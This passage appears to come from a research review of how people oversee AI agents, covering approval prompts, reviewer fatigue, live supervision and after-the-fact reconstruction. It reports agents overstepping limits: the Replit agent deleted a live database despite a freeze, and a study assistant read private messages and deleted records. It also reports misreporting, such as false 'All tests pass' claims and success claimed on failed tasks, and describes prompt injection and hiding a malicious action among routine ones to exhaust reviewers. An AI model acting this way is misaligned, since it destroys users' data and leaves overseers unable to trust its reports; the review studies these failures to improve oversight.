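Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate for auto mode was 2.4%, and it was lower than the rate for manual approval at every level of severity tested.

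These users, unlike the testers, had real work to lose. However, Anthropic did not assign them to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the jobs they gave the agent. The percentages are also shares of only the flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, for instance, the share with serious harm would fall even if auto mode had prevented nothing. The comparison supports the experiment's conclusion that auto mode did better, but it doesn't reliably measure how much better.

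In a prompt injection test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attack attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This result shows little about the reviewing model's effect, because on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off. For OpenAI's model in Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. This reduction is large, but the sandbox may account for part of it.

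### Everyday tasks and user-written rules

Yan studied people who do not work in software. In August 2026, 113 participants in the United States supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and planning. They received $10 and took about 11 minutes on average. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

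The study compared three designs. With per-action approval, 34 participants allowed or refused each of the 18 actions. With automatic review, used by 44 participants, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 participants set rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

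The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants completed nearly all the necessary actions under every design.

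The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 cases of overreach triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31. The table gives the share of participants who approved each action when a prompt appeared.

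| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automatic review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
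| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The airport call shows that people sometimes welcome overreach. Without that call, participants who approved each action individually would have refused about 68% of the overreach instead of 60%. But a third of them let the assistant permanently delete a work record that nobody had asked it to touch.

It is unclear why people who had written rules approved so much more. Those who chose "never" did not see a prompt, so the people who did see one were a more permissive group. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rules blocked less in total even when everything stopped by "never" is counted. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, but the original random sample gave a similar result. Participants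 reported feeling in control under all three designs, so their sense of control did not indicate how well a design protected them.

Many also changed their minds. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the task that the assistant should never take such an action alone, but then set a rule that produced a prompt. They approved the action in 24 of these cases. Blanket "never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach on this day, but participants could not know that when they wrote their rules, and only ten of the 35 chose it.

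In Yan's automatic review, unlike Anthropic's, the model either allowed an action or referred it to the participant, and never blocked one itself. It referred all seven cases of overreach, and participants approved 46% of them, although they knew that the assistant asked only when it was unsure. Blocking everything the model referred would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have stopped three necessary actions and left the participant without a ride to the airport.

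### How practitioners say they decide

Neither experiment recorded people's reasons, but Salerno and colleagues asked about them in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee found careful checking "exhausting", and another complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

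People mostly said they saved their attention for requests that looked risky. About three-quarters said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. In addition, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. Only 23.4% would never let an agent delete files, perhaps because many developers keep backups.

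This is a sensible way to handle hundreds of requests, but it fails when a harmful command looks like routine setup or when the user is in too much of a hurry to look. One interviewee admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which probably overstates how careful practitioners are. People who volunteer for a survey about agents may also be more interested in the subject than most users.

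### Why the studies give different pictures of people

People refused 13.6% of dangerous requests in Anthropic's experiment, and about 60% of overreaching actions in Yan's when they were asked to approve every action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) help explain the gap in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, because they varied the prompt. They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half about unsafe actions. In one example, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent has put the raw invoices in a file with an ordinary name and asks to send that.

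Participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action. They approved 43.3% when it gave the exact details of the tool call, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. They approved 24.2% when the prompt organised the same information around the consequence, by stating that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The last drop could be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear.

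| | Anthropic | Yan, per-action approval | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' task | Coding work, without knowing that refusals mattered | Supervising an assistant | Reviewing an agent's requests |
| Length | More than 50 prompts for some | 18 prompts | 12 decisions in about 20 minutes |
| How often danger or overreach appeared | Once per session | 7 of 18 actions | 6 of 12 actions |
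| Wording | A command | A plain description | From a short description to an explained consequence |
| At stake | No real project | No real money or data | No real consequences |
| Refused | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the prompt |

Session length explains only part of the gap, since Anthropic's testers did badly from the start. The wording of prompts seems to matter more. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" is easier to understand than a shell command, and in the study by Hossain and colleagues, giving people better information more than halved unsafe approvals. But even with the shortest prompt in that study, people refused 45% of unsafe requests, three times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

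Much of the remaining difference may come from how often dangerous requests appeared. Someone who finds a reason to refuse every second or third request will keep looking for one, but someone who has approved 40 harmless commands may have stopped. Research on visual search has found a similar pattern. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people were four times as likely to miss a threat when threats appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people mainly become less willing to report a threat, rather than less able to recognise one. In some of the studies they review, the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Users of agents often don't learn this, so rarity might matter less for permission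 prompts than for baggage screening.

Participants in all three experiments had little reason to fear a mistake, which may have made Anthropic's testers look more careless than they would be at work. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and the testers were working in one. A tester who noticed the dangerous command might reasonably have approved it because there was nothing to destroy. However, deadlines could make people less careful at work. One interviewee described giving up on reading anything when there were three hours left to deliver.

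The low figure is probably more accurate for a developer in a long session, who is thinking about something else and rarely sees a dangerous command. The higher figures may better fit someone who gets an occasional, clearly worded prompt about a purchase. An employee who has to approve 300 refunds a day is probably closer to the developer, even if each prompt is in plain English.

### Attention as a limited capacity

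Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how asking about more actions can make an agent less safe. The model assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then gets worse. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Turan simulated a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate, using 125 deliberately difficult actions. With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer caught every dangerous action up to the 25th request, but the share caught fell to half by the 50th and to a fifth from the 65th onwards. Asking about too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, while asking about too many tires the reviewer, who then misses more of them. Asking about every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, but asking about 64% of actions let through 42%.

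An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In the simulation, when the system asked about 88% of routine actions, the attacker had a 40% chance of success after 50 routine actions. When it asked about only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 routine actions.

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed decline and that nobody has yet fitted the curve to data from real reviewers. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the curve starts far too high. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% when tired, preventing fatigue would raise the catch rate by at most about 12 percentage points. Fewer prompts would help, but on these figures most dangerous commands would still get through unless the prompts also became easier to judge.

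### What the rates mean for 1,000 actions

The table shows what would happen if the rates from these studies held for an agent that proposes 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous. The figures for Anthropic's testers are based on the assumption that people refuse 3% of harmless requests, which is the overall refusal rate in Claude Code.

| Who decides | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions refused | Dangerous actions that run | Harmless actions stopped |
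|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, as in Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | 3% | 4.3 | 30 |
| A person, as in Yan's per-action approval | 59.6% | 5.9% | 2.0 | 59 |
| A person with the best prompt from Hossain and colleagues | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.2 | 141 |
| Auto mode, clearly dangerous commands | 89% | 0.4% | 0.6 | 4 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests tested by Ji and colleagues | 29.7% | 31.9% | 3.5 | 317 |

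Auto mode does best when the danger is clear, but on ambiguous requests it lets through more than half of the dangerous actions and stops nearly a third of the harmless ones. The best prompt makes people much safer reviewers, but reviewing takes a long time. Participants who saw it took a median of 33 seconds per decision, so 1,000 decisions would take more than nine hours. Reviewers would also probably do worse than the table suggests, because the rate comes from a study in which half the requests were unsafe.

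A reviewing model could reduce the person's work by sending them only the actions it would otherwise block. With clearly dangerous commands, it would flag about four or five dangerous actions and four harmless ones. Eight or nine prompts are too few to tire anyone, and about half would be dangerous, much as in the study by Hossain and colleagues. If the person did as well as participants with the best prompt, they would approve about 3.4 of the four harmless actions, but also about 1.1 dangerous ones that the model would have blocked. That is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does less than about three times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. This might be true of misfiling a document, but not of emailing 4,000 customers.

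If the person instead approved 46% of the dangerous actions, as participants did under Yan's automatic review, about two more would run than if the model had blocked them. This calculation counts every such approval as a mistake, but a user who understands the action and wants it has the right to approve it. None of these studies can reliably distinguish an informed approval from a careless one.

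### Planting harmless tests in real use

The most direct way to settle the question would be to study all three kinds of product using planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend to employers. In a chat agent, a prompt could propose sending an email to the wrong person. In a browser agent, it could show a basket with the wrong item or an inflated total. On an enterprise platform, a supervisor could receive a request to refund more than the customer paid. As in Anthropic's experiment, the software would cancel the planted action whatever the person answered. Unlike in that experiment, participants would be doing their own work, with their own money, data or job at stake.

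To compare people with reviewing models, product makers would need to assign users at random to manual approval or a reviewing model, and plant the same requests in both groups. Some requests should be ambiguous, since reviewing models do worst on those. The makers would also need to count how often each group refused harmless actions, because otherwise a model that blocked everything would score best. Users could agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they would happen.

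Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take further training. In one experiment, 102 students searched for a rare letter among similar ones. Extra trials that contained the letter, followed by feedback, helped them find it in the ordinary trials without causing more false alarms. In a later experiment, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, so practice at spotting wrong refund amounts might do little for someone who faces a prompt injection.

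Planted tests would also change what they measure, because they make danger more common. A study that planted one test in every 20 prompts might find people much more alert than they normally are. Comparing rates, such as one in 50 and one in 1,000, would show how strong this effect is. Planted tests may not be the best safeguard. In cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

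Mitchell and colleagues suggest also recording how long people take. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex, people may have stopped checking. But they warn that reviewers may try to look careful on this measure, for example by waiting ten seconds before clicking "approve". A planted error is harder to cheat on, because reviewers have to notice it to pass. Planted errors would also give companies a better test for reflexive approval, which Hsu and colleagues want them to look for in their logs. A 97% approval rate could come from a careful supervisor with a reliable agent or from one who never reads the prompts, but only the careful supervisor would consistently refuse planted requests to refund the wrong customer.

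## Can people supervise an agent while it works

Many harmful actions never trigger a confirmation prompt, because a standing rule allows them or the agent doesn't recognise the risk. The user can then prevent harm only by noticing what the agent is doing and stopping it in time. Watch mode and every stop button depend on users being able to do this.

### Avoiding problems and correcting them

Oversight can make an agent's mistakes rarer or make users better at correcting them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied both effects with 48 people in a live web environment. They compared four strategies that differed in how users delegated the work and how closely users stayed involved.

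The choice of strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Agents took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but users' success at stepping in when such actions occurred did not improve as much.

Chen and colleagues found that whether people intervened depended not only on which controls they had but also on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement. If an agent is booking a hotel through an unfamiliar website that no plan mentioned, for example, the user has to spot the address as pages go by, realise that it matters and act before the agent pays. A clear sign that something important is about to happen would therefore probably help more than another stop button.

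This gives some support for plan approval, though a plan may help partly by giving the agent clearer instructions rather than by making the user more watchful. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Supervising an agent can also change what a person notices. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 mock websites in the style of popular shops, social networks and video services. Each contained one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data.

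Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They did not know the study was about manipulation. As supervisors, they watched a recording of Operator at work, with its written plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it play, or disagree by skipping it.

People generally avoided more tricks when supervising. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their detailed results show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. The table includes the five tricks that caught supervisors most often and three others. The last column gives results from an earlier test in which Operator worked without a supervisor.

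| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising | Operator without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% | Stopped to ask |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% | Stopped to ask |
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% | Stopped to ask |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 46% | 82% | Stopped to ask |
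| Misleading claims about what other people did | 100% | 91% | Avoided it |
| A choice that leads somewhere unexpected | 70% | 92% | Avoided it |
| An extra item slipped into the basket | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |

Much of the improvement may come from Operator rather than from its supervisors. In the earlier test, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 tricks unaided, and on those 11 tasks supervisors had an average success rate of 98%. On the five tasks where Operator had stopped to ask, and the outcome depended more on a person, supervisors averaged 54%, which is still better than the 33% average for people working alone.

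Caution could also help participants avoid a trick they hadn't recognised. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, but this left the task unfinished.

Participants noticed less of the page when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised the bags might be too small.

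The two panels also divided participants' attention. Eight described switching back and forth between the plan and the actions, often missing quick changes. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the page. Having less attention for the page could matter even on an honest website, because a supervisor who sees only the kettle the agent selected can check its price but won't know that a better one was next to it.

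The individual percentages are imprecise because only about 11 people faced each trick in each condition. For example, the decline for misleading claims about other people came from a single participant. Supervising a recording is also easier in one respect than supervising a live agent, because pausing too late does no harm. The study therefore doesn't measure whether people react quickly enough.

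### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch a coding agent's errors when nothing draws attention to them. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six tasks. The agent edited their code directly, and they could inspect and test its work before moving on. The study therefore covers checking an agent's work between steps more than watching it live.

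The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two, a silent defect, which is an error the checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone on the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%. People with more experience of agents did no better than others.

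A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only one of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, and overall participants did about as well before a visible failure as after it. If the pattern is real, one correct result is enough to make people less alert, and employers who plant errors to keep reviewers attentive would have to do so often.

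The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain part of the increase.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People who use agents every day might learn to supervise them better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn here is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

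Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every edit has little need to interrupt because they can reject the next one, whereas someone who has turned off approval prompts has to watch and step in. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the way experienced users supervise is more effective.

There are other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. New and experienced users may also have differed from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February averaged about five a day.

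The agent may also do more in each turn for experienced users, which gives them more to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a prompt typically led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differed by the same amount, new users would interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times, even though experienced users interrupt more often per turn. This is only an illustration, because being an expert at a task is not the same as having used the product for a long time.

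Many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't show how many.

The agent also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a request and 11% to get approval before acting. These stops are useful because they bring the user back when there is something to decide. But an agent can ask only when it detects uncertainty, so one that confidently mistakes a live database for a test copy will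 carry on. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

A low interruption rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic uses these findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The data show that many experienced users choose not to work that way, but they do not show that these users stop as many dangerous actions as they would have refused if asked to approve each one. They may have refused few, since people rarely refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's later experiment.

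### How much people watch in practice

Developers may monitor their agents less than the interruption rates suggest. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and identified four forms of oversight, of which the developers talked most about reviewing the result. The developers rarely monitored an agent in real time, and those who did mostly skimmed. Before the agent started, one developer listed things it must never delete, while another just used the default settings. When planning with the agent, developers divided the work into small parts, and some wrote the most important piece of code themselves to show what they wanted.

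This preparation may partly make up for the lack of monitoring. A small task finishes quickly and its errors are easier to find, so developers could check the result instead of watching the agent work. They also relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an agent taking unusually long.

Noticing a problem did not always help developers fix it. One agent stayed off track even after receiving the right information, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Chen and colleagues likewise found that avoiding problems is easier than correcting them. However, the interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, for which quick glances may be less adequate.

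In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe people who watch more but do not always benefit. They interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company, including engineers, designers and researchers. Ten said they often watched the agent work, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the trace hard to follow, and one often missed the moment the agent finished, despite watching for it.

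Eleven of the 12 also switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. They could not predict whether a task would take seconds or an hour, so they did not know whether it was worth staying. Watching felt like wasted time, but people who left often stayed away longer than they intended and lost track of what the agent was doing.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, an assistant beside the main conversation that reads the agent's work and lists decisions it has made without asking. In a trial with 16 people, participants spent less time away from the task and felt more involved. They also noticed things they had forgotten to specify. For example, someone who had asked for a refund tool might see that the agent had decided not to set a maximum refund. However, participants reported a higher mental workload. The trial also measured attention and involvement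 rather than how many of the agent's errors participants caught.

### Running several agents at once

A single agent can produce text much faster than a person can read it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for coding agents, compared with about five for an average adult reader. It also cites an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent.

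Some developers now run several agents at once, often to avoid waiting for one to finish. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people who regularly did this, eight of whom typically ran three. All 14 found the coordination and monitoring demanding. Errors and requests for clarification needed immediate attention, but these were the signals participants most often missed. One described returning to a session and finding it stuck.

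ParallelPilot, a research tool, helps users divide up work, keeps a log for each agent and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers used it on short coding projects and also worked on a similar project without it. With the tool, they finished an average of 5.7 of six assigned tasks instead of 4.2, and the most agents they ran at once averaged 3.3 instead of 2.3. They also said that keeping track of the agents took less effort.

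But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. They also didn't have to review or merge the code, so the extra output may have contained more mistakes. A dashboard can show that an agent has a question or has finished, but someone still has to look at its work to judge whether it is right.

There is little evidence on supervising several agents, and even less on agents left in the background. The studies by Pu and Long had at most 16 participants at each stage, mostly or entirely from technology companies. Anthropic's report on expertise covers about 400,000 sessions but leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls "a substantial share of activity". None of these studies shows how many more errors people miss when they go from one agent to three, or how long a background agent's mistake goes unnoticed. Their results may also not apply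 to someone who leaves a dot to watch for price drops, or to a supervisor at the shop whose refund agent runs overnight.

### Measuring delay and harm

Interruption rates and feelings of control are poor substitutes for three more direct measurements: how long a person takes to notice that an agent has gone wrong, how long it takes to stop it, and how much harm it does in between. When an agent repeats the same error at a steady rate, a simple formula connects them:

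harm = errors per minute × harm per error × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

Suppose the refund agent issues two wrong £30 refunds a minute. If a supervisor takes ten minutes to notice and one minute to stop it, the shop loses £660. Halving the time to notice would save £300, but halving the time to stop would save only £30. Summer Yue, by contrast, noticed the deletions but struggled to stop OpenClaw.

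The formula doesn't suit a single irreversible error, such as a mistaken message to 4,000 customers, so researchers should report these errors separately from those that build up over time.

Researchers could plant errors to measure how long people take to notice an agent's mistakes, in addition to how they answer prompts, provided each error appeared at a known moment while the agent was working. They could compare people who watch one agent, leave it in the background while doing other work, or supervise several. The delays could also differ greatly between products. Someone watching a browser might notice a wrong purchase within seconds, but a shop's staff might not discover a mistaken overnight refund until morning.

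Researchers should measure the time to stop an agent up to the end of its last action, not just until the user presses a button or types a correction. The moment when the user notices a problem is harder to record. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably showed whether someone would catch a defect. Researchers may have to use the first visible response, such as opening the trace or questioning the agent, and ask participants about it afterwards. They should also count needless stops, just as studies of prompts need to count false alarms.

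Such a study could also test alarms, which might help people notice problems without watching constantly. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor that follows agents as they operate a computer and raises an alarm when a task seems to be going wrong. In one test, the alarms brought in a more capable AI overseer on 38 runs, and it rescued 23 of 70 tasks that would otherwise have failed. A person might do worse, because they would have to notice the alarm and then work out what the agent had been doing.

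## Can people find out afterwards what an agent did

When nobody catches a mistake while an agent is working, someone has to find out later what happened. They may have four records to go on, which can conflict: the agent's own summary, the trace shown to its user, the system's audit log, and the changed state of the world, such as an account balance.

Suppose the shop's refund agent handles J. Patel's complaint overnight and swaps two digits of the order number.

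| Record | What it contains the next day |
|---|---|
| Agent's summary | "J. Patel has received a £34 refund" |
| Trace | "Found order 1182. Issued refund. Sent apology" |
| Audit log | A request to refund £34 on order 1128, which the payment service accepted |
| State of the world | The payment to the other customer failed because their card had expired |

A supervisor who reads only the summary or the trace will close the case. One who opens the audit log will find the wrong order number and may try to recover £34 from the other customer. Only the payment service's own records show that no money has moved and that the shop still owes Patel a refund.

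### What people miss in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that operates web pages and shows a trace of text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could correct it as it worked. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, collecting recipes in five of ten, and comparing the cost of aquarium tickets and annual passes in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

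The failed pizza order is a real example of mismatched records. The participant had added side dishes, and the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items.

The second study tested shorter displays of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart encourages that mistake because an agent can visit the right pages in a sensible order and still misread a price.

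For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace and linked each requirement to the steps and screenshots that supported it. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this interface and 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace. When they found an error, it took them an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The detailed results imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Their confidence in those missed cases averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

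The green ticks on the checklist may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so they also ticked requirements that the agent had wrongly recorded as met. The new interface made that account easier to read but no more accurate. A checklist that took the cart's contents from the shop's website would have let people check the agent's account against an independent source.

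### What agents leave out of their reports

Many users read an agent's final message before its trace, if they read the trace at all. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' stated plans, tool calls and final messages in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers, most of whom used Claude Code.

A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the report referred to 9.4% of the actions. When a model reconstructed the types of action from the report alone, it scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is a weak warning sign.

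Much of what the reports omitted may not matter, since few people want a list of every file an agent opened. The method also matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all 12 files" would count as mentioning only one. A more useful measure would be how often reports leave out consequential actions. The sessions included 1,148 actions that looked irreversible, such as deleting whole folders, but the study gives no separate figure for how often the reports mentioned them.

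Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. They sorted the steps in all three records into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated:

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

R is the sequence of steps in the report, |R| is the number of those steps, P is the plan and L is the log of tool calls. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both records. If all four steps in a report match the plan but only two match the log, the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

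The median was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log. But the number rose as agents departed further from their plans. Reports tended to match the log better when agents did what they had planned, but this reversed when agents abandoned most of the plan. A report may therefore be least reliable about the sequence of work when the agent has departed from its plan. Part of this pattern could come from the method, which classified plans and reports by their wording but tool calls mainly by the tool's name. If a phrase was misclassified in both the plan and the report, the agent would appear to have departed from its plan without reporting it.

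Some reports contained plainly false statements. One included "All tests pass" although the agent had run no tests, and another described sending changes to a remote server, which the agent had not done. It is unclear how common this is. A model classified 35.3% of claims as unsupported, but its classifications agreed poorly with a human check, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from that figure.

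*CURA* has firmer evidence on false claims of success, because its researchers scored each task independently of the agent's report. Their agent attempted 361 tasks on a computer desktop and failed to complete 71. It claimed success on 64 of those 71 and declared failure on none, although it had an explicit way to do so. On the other seven, it ran out of steps or a content filter stopped it.

In total, the agent claimed success on 331 tasks and was right about 267 of them (80.7%). It completed 80.3% of all the tasks, so a claim of success added almost nothing to what the user could have guessed from its general success rate. A smaller agent on the same tasks also claimed success in many failed runs.

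The researchers found no evidence of deliberate deception. A separate check at the start refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks, but problems arose once the agent had begun working. In one failed run, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported it as done. A user who could see that reasoning would have been warned, but only ten of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index showed both detailed actions and reasoning.

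### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, had warned the agent 11 times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which included records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

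Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running unauthorised commands and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". The agent also said it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although SaaStr describes nine days of building. More seriously, it wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier version, would not work. He tried anyway and got the data back.

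The Stack pointed out that Replit's published instructions already described a rollback that included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. That would mean the agent made the false statement because it lacked information, but SaaStr also accuses it of trying to conceal the deletion. Either way, a user who believed the statement might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

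An agent's confession can sound frank and still be wrong about the damage. In other cases, an agent correctly admits its mistake. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and admitted it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

### Undo, backups and staged changes

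Undo reverses a single change, whereas a backup is a separate copy of the data made at a particular time. If the shop makes a backup at midnight and an agent deletes the order list at four that afternoon, restoring the backup recovers the orders placed before midnight but not the ones placed that day.

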